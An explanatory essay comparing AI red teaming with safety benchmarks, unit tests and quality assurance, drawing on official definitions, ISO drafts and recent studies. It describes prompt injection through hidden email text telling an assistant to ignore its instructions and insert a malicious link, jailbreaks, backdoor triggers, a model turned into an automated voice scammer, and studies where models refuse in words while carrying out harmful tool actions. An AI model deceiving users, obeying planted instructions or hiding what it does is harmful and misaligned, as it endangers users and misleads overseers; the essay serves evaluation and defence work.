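# AI red teaming compared with safety benchmarks, unit tests and quality assurance

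## Four ways of testing an AI system

AI red teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm, usually by acting as an adversary would. Developers also score models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs, run unit tests, which check individual pieces of software, and carry out quality assurance, the general work of making sure a product meets its requirements. It is not settled whether red teaming is a different kind of testing from these or only a more aggressive one.

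The distinction matters because a claim of red teaming can mislead people about how a model was tested. Suppose a company gives its model a published list of 500 harmful requests, finds that the model refuses 495 of them, and announces a red-teaming result of 99 per cent. A customer will wrongly assume that somebody tried to get round the refusals. The same requests might work quite often if a user reworded them or spread them over several messages, and the company wouldn't know. Vague laws can create a similar problem, because a developer required only to do "testing" may pick the cheapest test that fits the word. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that regulators who use "red-teaming" for AI testing in general will probably leave their requirements "wide open for interpretation".

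Researchers also blur the line between red teaming and benchmarks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers that present their work as red teaming of language models. Those papers reuse AdvBench, a fixed collection of 520 harmful requests, more than any other test material. A researcher can start from a fixed request and then attack the model with many altered versions of it, so reusing AdvBench does not by itself make a paper a benchmark study. But a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether the requests were altered. Government evaluators classify these methods differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, leaves red teaming out of its guidance on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* and counts automated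 refusal testing as red teaming.

The choice of test can also change the result. In a pilot study, NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, tested three chatbot applications with a preset list of prompts, which it called "model testing", and with red teaming by people told to break the applications' rules. It then gave each application a risk score from 0 to 10 for each test. Two applications looked riskier under red teaming. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the preset prompts and 2.88 under red teaming, and an assistant meant to discuss television series without revealing the plot scored 2.29 and 3.55. A meal planner looked much riskier on the preset prompts, scoring 6.30 compared with 3.39 under red teaming. The scores are weak evidence, because the television assistant faced only three preset prompts and the meal planner eight, some of them pointed (one asked for hamburgers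 "the more raw, the better"), and the red-team scores partly reflect the testers' own impressions.

### From war games to chatbots

The idea of appointing someone to take the other side is centuries old, with roots in warfare and religion, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The paper traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations of this sort, and Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team explore which company should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. The teams in these exercises were not looking for software bugs. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original activity as a strategic exercise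 in adversarial thinking.

By the 1970s, the US government and its contractors were sending "tiger teams" to break into time-sharing computers, which many users reached over communication lines. The teams nearly always succeeded. Security specialists now distinguish two descendants of that work, penetration testing and red teaming, which outsiders often confuse. In a penetration test, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, authorised experts or AI systems simulate attacks on a computer system, network or application so that its owner can fix the weaknesses first. The owner's staff usually know about the test. A red team imitates a particular opponent and pursues whatever that opponent would want, by any route the rules allow, often without warning the defenders. In NIST's glossary, a red team emulates "a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities",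 and a red team exercise targets an organisation's missions and business processes. For example, a penetration tester succeeds by finding flaws in a payroll server, whereas a red team told to divert the payroll might do it by telephoning a clerk.

Such exercises need limits, so security teams write rules of engagement that state what the team may attack, by what means, and whom to call if something breaks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) urges AI red teams to adopt both these rules and the security teams' practice of imitating realistic adversaries, which suggests that many have not adopted either.

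Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team began by looking for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, the team spent more and more of its time on harmful content, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. The term reached the public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight language models. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET cites some experts who thought this was closer to stress testing software than to red teaming as security professionals know it.

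They had a point, since typing prompts into a chatbot involves no surprise, no staff to deceive and no organisation to defend. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that an exercise in critical thinking has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. But *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public exercises like the DEF CON event partly to hacking and content moderation, through which technology companies came to enlist ordinary users as testers.

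### Who does what, and what counts as success

The four practices differ first in some plain practical respects.

| | Who does it | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Specialists, outside experts, members of the public, or other AI models | A target, an opponent to imitate, and freedom to change approach | Examples of failure and the steps that led to them, sometimes a rate | The tester finds a failure |
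| Safety benchmark | Anyone with access to the model | A fixed set of test inputs and a fixed scoring rule | A score that others can compare | The system scores well |
| Unit test | Usually the programmer who wrote the component | One chosen input and the result it should give | Pass or fail | The component passes |
| Quality assurance | Testers, engineers and managers | The product's requirements | A record of which requirements the product meets | The product meets them all, or enough of them to release |

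The exercises covered by the first row vary widely. Feffer and colleagues compared six early exercises on language models and found three types of team: hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and language models that attack other models. The make-up of the team affected the findings. Crowd workers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones could go untested, while experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Public disclosure also varied. One exercise ended with the release of 38,961 recorded attacks, but in half of the six cases the companies published no specific examples of harmful behaviour.

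Benchmark writers decide the questions and how to score them before testing any model. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that publishes testing tools, gives a typical item in its *Moonshot Primer* (2024), in which the model must mark as true or false the statement that nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is Indian and comes with braised chicken. Because the right answer is fixed, a second evaluator can give the same item to another model the next year and compare the results. For open-ended answers, a written scoring guide replaces the answer key, and another language model often applies it. The foundation compares this with red teaming, which it says conventionally relies on people writing prompts to find new misbehaviour.

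A unit test is narrower than either. It automatically checks that one component gives the specified result on a chosen input. Programmers rerun unit tests after every change, and a test they rerun to check that an old fault has not come back is called a regression test. All these tests need a specification, a statement of what the system should and should not do, to define the correct result.

Quality assurance (QA) covers all of an organisation's work to ensure that a product meets its requirements. This includes validation, which NIST, using the wording of the international quality standard ISO 9000, defines as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. QA is broader than the other three methods. It can include unit tests and benchmark runs, and it also includes red teaming when a company requires that an outside team attack the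 product before launch.

### One email assistant, tested four ways

To explain their method, Bullwinkel and colleagues use the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. Ordinary software fetches the messages and passes the text to a language model, which writes a summary. Suppose a small filter then removes any link to a website on a list of known malicious addresses before the user reads the summary.

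A unit test of this product might check only the filter. The programmer gives the filter a made-up summary with two links, one of which is on the list, and the test passes if the filter removes that link and leaves the other. The test does not use the language model and takes a fraction of a second.

A benchmark item would test the model. The benchmark might contain 300 emails, some with a planted instruction addressed to whatever software reads them. Item 112 might be a delivery notice with an instruction to add a particular sentence to the summary, and an assistant would pass if that sentence did not appear. Every assistant on the market would get the same 300 emails and a score out of 300.

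For the QA check, suppose the product's summaries are required to mention every deadline in the original message. A tester draws 200 messages, compares each with its summary, and counts the missed deadlines. A missed deadline is a defect even though nobody is attacking the system, and it may well be the defect that bothers customers most.

The red-team exercise starts from an opponent. In a case Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, a scammer sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and put a malicious link in its output. The user trusts the summary, clicks the link, and loses data or gets malware. A red teamer playing the scammer would send a first email, read the summary, and revise the next email accordingly. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or revises to suit the particular system and its defences. The red teamer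 might also notice that the filter checks only for addresses on its list, so the user can still end up with a malicious link even though the unit test correctly passed.

The description of the scammer is a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse a system and with what aims, access and resources. This scammer can send the user mail but cannot log in to the account or alter the software. If the attacker were instead a dishonest employee of the company that runs the assistant, the team would have to try quite different attacks.

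The scammer's trick is a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because language models often don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections share some techniques, but a jailbreak is usually carried out by the user, who in the email assistant's case is the victim.

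A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, then decides whether the attempt worked. If the scammer's address appears in the summary as plain text that the user cannot click, judges would disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A rule that looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse, but a human reader may well see no plausible harm.

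The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P), which equals 1 if the response R to the harmful request P counts as a success and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, the rate is the sum of these values divided by the number of attempts. If 3 of the scammer's 40 emails get a link into the summary, the rate is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent, although the scammer needs only one email to succeed.

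### Where the difference might lie

The literature describes seven features that might separate red teaming from the other three methods. They overlap, since a tester who plays an opponent will usually adapt as well, and none is obviously decisive.

1. Purpose. Benchmarks measure failures that somebody has already described, while red teams look for ones that nobody had thought to list. Microsoft's team argues from this that the two are separate activities. An official named Przybocki made a similar claim for NIST's pilot in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*: red teaming and field testing with human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time".

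2. Adaptivity. The scammer's second email depends on what happened to the first, whereas item 112 stays the same whatever the assistant did with item 111. NIST's questionnaire for its red teamers included the question whether they had had to adapt their strategy, which would make no sense for a preset list of prompts.

3. Target. A unit test covers a component and a benchmark usually covers a model. A red team can take on the whole product along with the people who use it, though in practice it often does not: CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that most exercises look at a single model in isolation.

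4. Kind of evidence. Red teams traditionally brought back descriptions of weaknesses and of the attacks that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that they now increasingly bring back attack success rates, and a rate looks a lot like a benchmark score.

5. Adversarial intent. This seems to be part of the very name, and most participants in a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods. Some practitioners dissent. Microsoft's red team, for one, also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

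6. Independence. Programmers test their own code as a matter of course. A US military doctrine note, quoted in FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, wants red teams "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, so that the same institutional pressures do not shape the work of both.

7. Timing. Unit tests run at every change to the code, and real attackers keep going for as long as a product is in use. Red teaming could follow either rhythm, or happen once before launch. Singapore's media and technology regulator, in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, places benchmark tests and red teaming alike in the period before an application goes live.

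## How official definitions draw the line

Official definitions disagree about whether AI red teaming needs an adversary. Several US agencies adopted the definition in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, *Executive Order 14110*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition is still in use.

### The American definition

The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, gives the full definition in two sentences. The first defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often in a controlled environment and with the developers' help. According to the second, dedicated red teams "most often" do this work, using adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

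The definition requires only a structured testing effort that aims to find flaws or vulnerabilities in an AI system. It qualifies everything else with "often", so a test can be red teaming without a controlled environment, the developers' help, a dedicated team or adversarial methods.

Read literally, the definition covers a lot of ordinary QA. The tester who counts missed deadlines in the email assistant's summaries is red teaming, because the work is structured, a missed deadline is a flaw, and the assistant is an AI system, even though nobody has attacked anything. Running the 300-email benchmark also counts, at least if the company does it to find weaknesses and not just to compare products. The unit test of the link filter is harder to classify, because the filter is ordinary software but is part of an AI system.

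If "most often" only describes typical red teaming, the definition relies on readers' common sense to exclude activities such as counting missed deadlines. That is reasonable in a dictionary but riskier in a legal text, and this one required developers of powerful models to report red-team results to the government.

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, who analysed the order while it was in force, also concluded that it did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. They called its version of red teaming an "umbrella term" for potentially many kinds of test, arguably including penetration testing, automated scanning and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They warned against treating these activities as the same. In their view, the activities share an overall purpose but differ in approach and method, so doing one does not amount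 to doing the others.

The order's broad definition included failures that a definition limited to break-ins would leave out, such as a chatbot giving discriminatory answers to ordinary customers. Geiger and Chopra welcomed the attention to such failures, but pointed out that someone who looks for them might be a red teamer under the order and still lack the legal protection that security researchers have. US law gives some protection to good-faith security research, for example through an exemption from part of copyright law. It was unclear whether that protection extended to someone who gets a model to produce biased output, because bias is not strictly a security matter.

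Geiger and Chopra thought that later NIST guidance might narrow the definition, but NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* does not. The entry takes its wording from a NIST publication on secure software development and contains only the first sentence of the order's definition. The missing sentence only described the usual case, so leaving it out doesn't change which tests qualify. But it was the definition's only hint that red teaming normally involves an adversary. The same glossary has a separate entry for "red team", which describes a group whose whole job is to emulate an adversary.

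### The security definition

That older entry reflects how security specialists use the word. A current example is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The manual sets out eight phases, most of which follow the course of an intrusion. After planning, the team gathers information about its target, maps the places where it could attack, exploits a weakness and tries to keep the access it has gained. It then works out how much damage was possible, reports its findings and sees to the repairs. About half of these phases would not apply to the tester who counts missed deadlines.

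CSET relied on the security meaning in 2023 when it likened the prompting at DEF CON to stress testing and boundary testing. A stress test pushes a program beyond its normal load to see when it breaks. A boundary test tries values at the edge of what the program should accept. If a form takes ages from 18 to 120, for instance, the tester enters 17, 18, 120 and 121.

CSET also objected that the prompting approach leaves out the many AI systems that don't take written instructions but still need testing. Even for chatbots, it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model, extracting private data through a connected plug-in, or planting a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave whenever a particular trigger word appears. CSET pointed to Google and NVIDIA as companies with a wider view. NVIDIA's programme covered all of a model's development and included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk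 through an imagined failure.

The objection about coverage is right, because a team that only types prompts will not discover that anyone with a stolen password can download the model. The comparison with boundary testing is less convincing, because prompt attacks often have an adversary. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud usually has only the chat window, and will try one wording after another until something works. A tester who does the same is closely imitating that person. The tester also has no known boundary like the number 18, since nobody can specify in advance where a model will stop refusing.

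The comparison fits better for some of the DEF CON challenges, such as the maths problems, because it is hard to think of an opponent who would gain much from a wrong answer. So a prompting exercise can meet the security definition if the testers start from a threat model and try what the opponent it describes would try.

Majumdar and colleagues want to widen the definition in another way. From the earliest concept onwards, their red team would examine whether a proposed solution suits the problem, what assumptions lie behind the design, and how the organisation governs its technology. Such a team reviewing the email assistant might ask why summaries need to contain links at all, a question that requires no attack and could be the most useful one anyone asks about the product.

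### Red teaming in the international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are writing a series of documents on testing AI, numbered 42119. The series treats red teaming as one part of testing. Part 7 covers red teaming, and part 8 includes it among the methods for assessing quality.

The series builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a set of standards meant for any organisation doing any form of software testing. *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025*, the overview published in November 2025, explains how to apply those standards to AI. They cover basic concepts, the processes for organising and running tests, test documentation, and techniques for designing test cases. The processes allow for unscripted as well as scripted tests, so a red teamer who reads one answer before deciding what to try next can still follow them. The overview also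 takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong with a system and choose their tests accordingly, much as a red team does when it starts from a threat model.

*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives the planned scope of part 7, which covers all types of AI system. Part 7 is to set out definitions, ways of identifying risks and routes of attack, methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. The methods should align with the 29119 processes "as appropriate", which gives the drafters a lot of latitude. For the email assistant, alignment would probably mean that the red team writes a plan, logs its attempts and reports them in a standard form, but can still write whatever emails it likes.

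Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 deals with systems that take written prompts and produce text. According to ISO, it covers the assessment of quality, "which encompasses safety", with red teaming among the methods. The proposal for the document, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* on the website of BSI, the British standards body, separates red teaming from benchmarking. It describes red teaming as "an adversarial and dynamic process" that relies on the ingenuity of people or models, whereas benchmarking implies a target or criteria defined beforehand. The proposal calls the two approaches complementary and aims to explain the advantages and limits of each.

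The same proposal restricts red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs some of that material from the model's outputs. The drafters explain that governments and companies mostly red team by prompting. This is the narrow usage that CSET complained about. A company could follow part 8 carefully without ever checking whether an outsider could steal its model.

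The drafters also want consistent, reproducible assessments, which is in some tension with a "dynamic" process. To allow for both, they specify objectives and leave the details open. For example, they don't intend to set a minimum number of prompts. That gives red teams the freedom they need, but two teams that meet the same objectives could still do very different amounts of work.

Neither document is finished. In June 2026 ISO listed both at stage 20.00, meaning that a committee has registered a new project. In late August the German standards body DIN still listed part 7 as an approved work item in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. A working group has prepared a draft of part 8. In EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the Singaporean government presented part 8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, ahead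 of a committee meeting that April. However, part 8 will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are not yet ready for a full standard. The wording may change before publication, and no company can yet truthfully claim that its red teaming complies with either part.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also placed red teaming within software testing. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, call it a foundational component of safety and security evaluation. In a passage quoted by ExecutiveGov, they argue for treating AI testing and evaluation as a subset of software testing and evaluation so that AI evaluators can build on decades of earlier work. This is a good practical reason to share methods and paperwork, but it doesn't establish how closely red teaming resembles the other tests in the subset.

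### Red teaming contrasted with benchmarks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks and red teaming together as common ways of assessing risk, then contrasts them. Unlike benchmarks, red teams can adapt their work to the system they are testing, for instance by designing inputs to bring out its worst behaviour or unexpected failures. But this flexibility also makes their results depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers question whether red teaming can give reproducible results.

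Their wording makes adaptation an advantage of red teaming rather than a requirement, so a team that read out prepared prompts would still be a red team, though it would be wasting its main strength. They are also slightly inconsistent about whether a red team has to act as an adversary. In a table of methods, they define red teaming as an exercise in which people or automated systems "pretend to be an adversary" and attack an organisation's technology. In the main text, they define a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, which is much closer to the definition in the American order.

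The table below sets out what each definition requires. "Not stated" means that the wording neither requires the feature nor rules it out.

| Definition | An adversary? | Adaptation? | A dedicated team? | A system-level target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No, only usual | Not stated | No, only usual | An AI system, broadly defined |
| NIST, "artificial intelligence red-teaming" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | An AI system |
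| NIST, "red team" | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes, a whole organisation |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, including governance |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, planned scope | Not stated, but covers routes of attack | Not stated | Not stated | Any type of AI system |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, proposal | Yes | Yes, "dynamic" | No, people or models | No, text systems attacked through prompts |
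| Bengio and colleagues, table of methods | Yes | No, but an advantage | A group of people or automated systems | Yes, an organisation's technology |

Bengio and colleagues treat adaptation as a key advantage of red teaming over benchmarks, but only the proposal for part 8 includes it in its description of red teaming. A regulator who uses one of the other definitions will therefore have trouble rejecting a fixed list of prompts for never being revised, and one who uses the American definition can't insist on an adversary either.

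Red teaming can be a form of testing and still differ from other forms. In 2023, CSET called red teaming a single phase in a broader process and objected to using the term for all AI testing, and in 2025 it again counted red teaming among AI evaluations. Similarly, audits and bookkeeping are both part of accounting, but a company that must give its investors an audit can't send them its ledgers instead. ISO can classify red teaming under testing and quality assessment, and a regulator who has asked for a red-team exercise can still reject a benchmark score, as long as the rules specify the feature that the benchmark lacks.

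## Finding unknown harms and scoring known ones

In January 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published eight lessons from its work, and the third was that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. This is probably the best-known argument for treating the two as separate, and it rests mainly on red teams' ability to find harms that nobody has listed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are practitioners, draw their lessons from more than 80 operations and describe instructive cases, but they don't report a controlled comparison. Such a comparison might test the same 20 products with a red team and a benchmark, then count the serious failures each missed. NIST's pilot study did compare the two kinds of test, but only by risk scores, which don't show whether anyone had foreseen the failures behind them. The strength of Microsoft's claim therefore depends mainly on its reasoning.

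### Working backwards from a harm

Microsoft's testers begin with the harm a product could do and work backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. With the email assistant, they might start from a customer who loses money to a fraudster. That could happen because a summary includes a malicious link or leaves out a warning from the customer's bank. The testers would choose their attacks after identifying these routes. A tester who started from a collection of known jailbreaks might never think of the missing warning, because it doesn't require a jailbreak.

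This method depends on knowing where people will use the product. Microsoft's example is a language model that makes things up, which matters much less in a creative writing assistant than in a tool that summarises patient records. A benchmark of factual accuracy would give the model the same score in both cases.

The paper's main example is an automated scam. New models seemed likely to be more persuasive than older chatbots, so the team asked what a criminal could do with one. They got a model to accept the aim of deceiving someone and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim, with no human on the scammer's side. A benchmark prompt to write a fraudulent message would have shown only whether the model refused. However, a demonstration like this can't show how many people would fall for the scam.

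### Harms that nobody has listed

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't set their reasoning out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A benchmark scores only harms that somebody has already described.
2. New capabilities and new settings create harms that nobody has described.
3. So people need something other than a benchmark to find those harms.

Most benchmarks fit the description in the first step. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover. Of these, 170 tested for known problems with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of problems that researchers had anticipated but did not fully understand. Only two uncovered risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, and they warn that their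 counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

Those two exceptions show that a benchmark can produce surprises. In one, researchers had a language model write test questions in bulk, and the answers revealed unexpected failures, including some that got worse as models got larger. A fixed test can also surprise anyone who reads the outputs. Suppose the email assistant leaves the planted sentence out of its summary of item 112 but adds the user's home address for no apparent reason. The scoring rule records a pass, but a person reading the summary sees a privacy failure that the benchmark's writers never considered. So the first step is true of benchmark scores, but people can learn more by reading the outputs.

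Benchmark writers can only test for what they can imagine, a limit that McIntosh and colleagues stress in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). Red teamers have limited imaginations too, but they can adapt to what they see as they test.

There is good evidence that new capabilities bring new harms. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to hold spoken conversations, red teamers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. Nobody writing a benchmark for text chatbots would have had a reason to test for that. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the case and explains that outside testers help where no reliable benchmark exists and the developer doesn't yet know what a good one would measure. This is a company's account of its own programme, but the discovery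 is specific and easy to understand.

Known harms can cause new problems in a new setting. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested a small open model in six languages with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3 per cent. Software did the translating and the judging, and no native speakers checked the results, so the figures for individual languages are uncertain. Still, an existing list of harms exposed the problem once someone thought to translate it.

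Microsoft's scam case raises a similar difficulty. Fraud has been on lists of AI harms for years, but an automated caller that talks a victim into a payment is a much more specific danger. Whether it counts as a new harm depends on how broadly one describes it. It is more useful to ask whether any existing benchmark item would have exposed the danger, and an item that only tests whether a model will write a scam letter probably wouldn't have.

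### Can a benchmark keep up?

A benchmark's owners can add new harms as they learn of them. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) automates much of this work. Its software reads 16 sources of government policy and legislation, compares new clauses with an existing list of 314 risks, and proposes a new category when nothing on the list fits. Other language models then write test prompts for that category. The first update drew on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions and added 21 categories, including the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own.

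Security researchers have proposed something similar. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose compilers update the basket of goods as people's shopping changes. It suggests regularly generating new tasks from public catalogues of software vulnerabilities.

A defender of Microsoft's argument can reply that all this renewal depends on earlier discovery. A regulator had to think of model theft before Naphade and colleagues' software could process text about it, and somebody had to find each flaw listed in a vulnerability catalogue. The delay can also be long. Ten of the 31 clauses came from a NIST document published in July 2024, two years before the updated benchmark appeared. More frequent updates would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

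I think this reply succeeds against the idea that renewal makes discovery unnecessary. It doesn't establish that red teams have to make the discoveries.

Real attackers discover many unknown harms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes software that monitors live conversations passing through a safety filter for new kinds of jailbreak and for harmful subjects the filter doesn't cover. The researchers turned three jailbreak techniques and three neglected subjects found this way into test sets, without a red team. The drawback is that the software can find an attack only after somebody has tried it on a working product, and a company would usually prefer to hear about it from its own testers.

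Incident reports are another source, but Gaikwad points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so the benchmark's owners may never learn of harms to people whom English-speaking journalists rarely cover.

Red teams often retry known failures. They reuse AdvBench heavily, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 practitioners, some of whom build their attack collections by repurposing existing ones. The paper argues that current practice covers narrow slices of risk, such as those that are easy to measure or have caused a public controversy. Automation doesn't necessarily help because, as Gaikwad observes, a program that searches for ways to produce the harms on a list can search very thoroughly without revealing that the list is incomplete.

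Gaikwad therefore wants evaluators to measure how well testers search for the harms on a given list separately from how quickly they add new ones. Automated red teaming is good at searching for listed harms, but to add new ones, Gaikwad favours people who know the places where a system will be used. Gaikwad proposes testing this view by comparing local evaluators with an automated attacker that works from an English-centred list. The view would be wrong if the attacker found locally specific harms as often as the local evaluators did.

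Under this division, a red team working through a standard list does much the same job as a benchmark, though perhaps more thoroughly. Microsoft's argument applies to open-ended red teaming, where testers may report harms that nobody asked them to look for.

Once developers have found such a harm, they can turn it into a benchmark. OpenAI used its red-team data to build an automatic check for departures from GPT-4o's approved voices. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate a larger test set from red teamers' prompts. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

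### Models, products and systems

Microsoft's other main reason for separating the two activities is that many failures arise from combining a model with its tools and data. Its red team tests whole products, and reports that simple attacks on a product's weak points tend to work better than complex algorithms aimed at the model alone. The team got into one product through an outdated video-processing component, which a benchmark that only tests a model's answers couldn't have revealed.

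Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) work at Scale AI, which provides data and testing to AI developers. Their paper, *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, calls the trained neural network the model and the application built on it the product. It defines the system as the product in its surroundings, including its users, the engineers who run it and any monitoring. In the email example, the language model is the model, the assistant with its link filter is the product, and the system also includes the scammer, the customer and whoever handles complaints.

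Several experiments support Microsoft's point that a model's behaviour in a chat window is a poor guide to its behaviour in a product. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, as a chatbot and as an agent that could act by using software tools. It refused 58 per cent of the requests as a chatbot and 3 per cent as an agent. The researchers traced much of the change to the format of the tool descriptions. When they rewrote the descriptions from a structured computer format into ordinary text, the model's internal activity again distinguished harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as it had in chat.

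Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on matched requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when tools were available. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference. Adding safety reminders to the developer's instructions cut the figure for one model, Gemma 3 27B, from 25 to 3 per cent. A company that uses this model can't tell from the model's chat score which of those two figures is closer to its own product's.

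Larger models have the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out with a tool. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it was retrieving and exporting clinical data. The researchers still counted 219 such cases when the instructions included safety reminders.

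These results count against relying on chat benchmarks, but Gupta and colleagues and Cartagena and Teixeira also used benchmarks to get theirs. Both teams gave models fixed requests and simulated tools, and used fixed rules to decide which actions were forbidden. So a benchmark can test a model together with its tools. It can also unintentionally test a provider's service instead of the model. In the AIR-BENCH Live results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because their providers' filters blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model, so the scores don't measure how the models themselves would have answered.

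Benchmark writers can also focus on a particular group of users. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, with conversations in which the teenager reveals a problem directly, hints at it, presents it as fiction or discloses it gradually. They tested the models people use through ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and weighted failures by severity and by how common each problem is among teenagers. By contrast, 68 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed relied on single exchanges with an isolated model.

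The developer of the email assistant could also run all 300 benchmark emails through the finished product, including its link filter, but couldn't test every combination of circumstances. An assistant with ten tools can use three different ones in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences for each email. A red team can't try them all either, but it can follow up on the ones that start to go wrong.

CSET noted that red teams often test only a model instead of the whole system. Majumdar and colleagues describe two legitimate levels of red teaming, one for the model and one for the system throughout its life. Testing whole systems is good advice for red teams, but it doesn't distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, since either method can be used at either level.

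### Testing a product against its own rules

Wang and colleagues think much academic red teaming tackles the wrong problems. Researchers test models against general ideas of harm, although a tool for novelists may need to describe violence that a maths tutor for children should avoid. The paper recommends that red teams test a product against its own safety specification, with a clear task and a clear definition of a breach.

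It also calls for realistic threat models. An attacker who uses a company's hosted model has limited attempts, because the company may notice and ban the account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so there is little point in assuming they will only type clever prompts. Attackers can also spread a request over a long conversation, which defences trained on single messages often fail to stop. A team testing the email assistant should therefore allow the scammer a plausible number of emails and time to learn from the replies.

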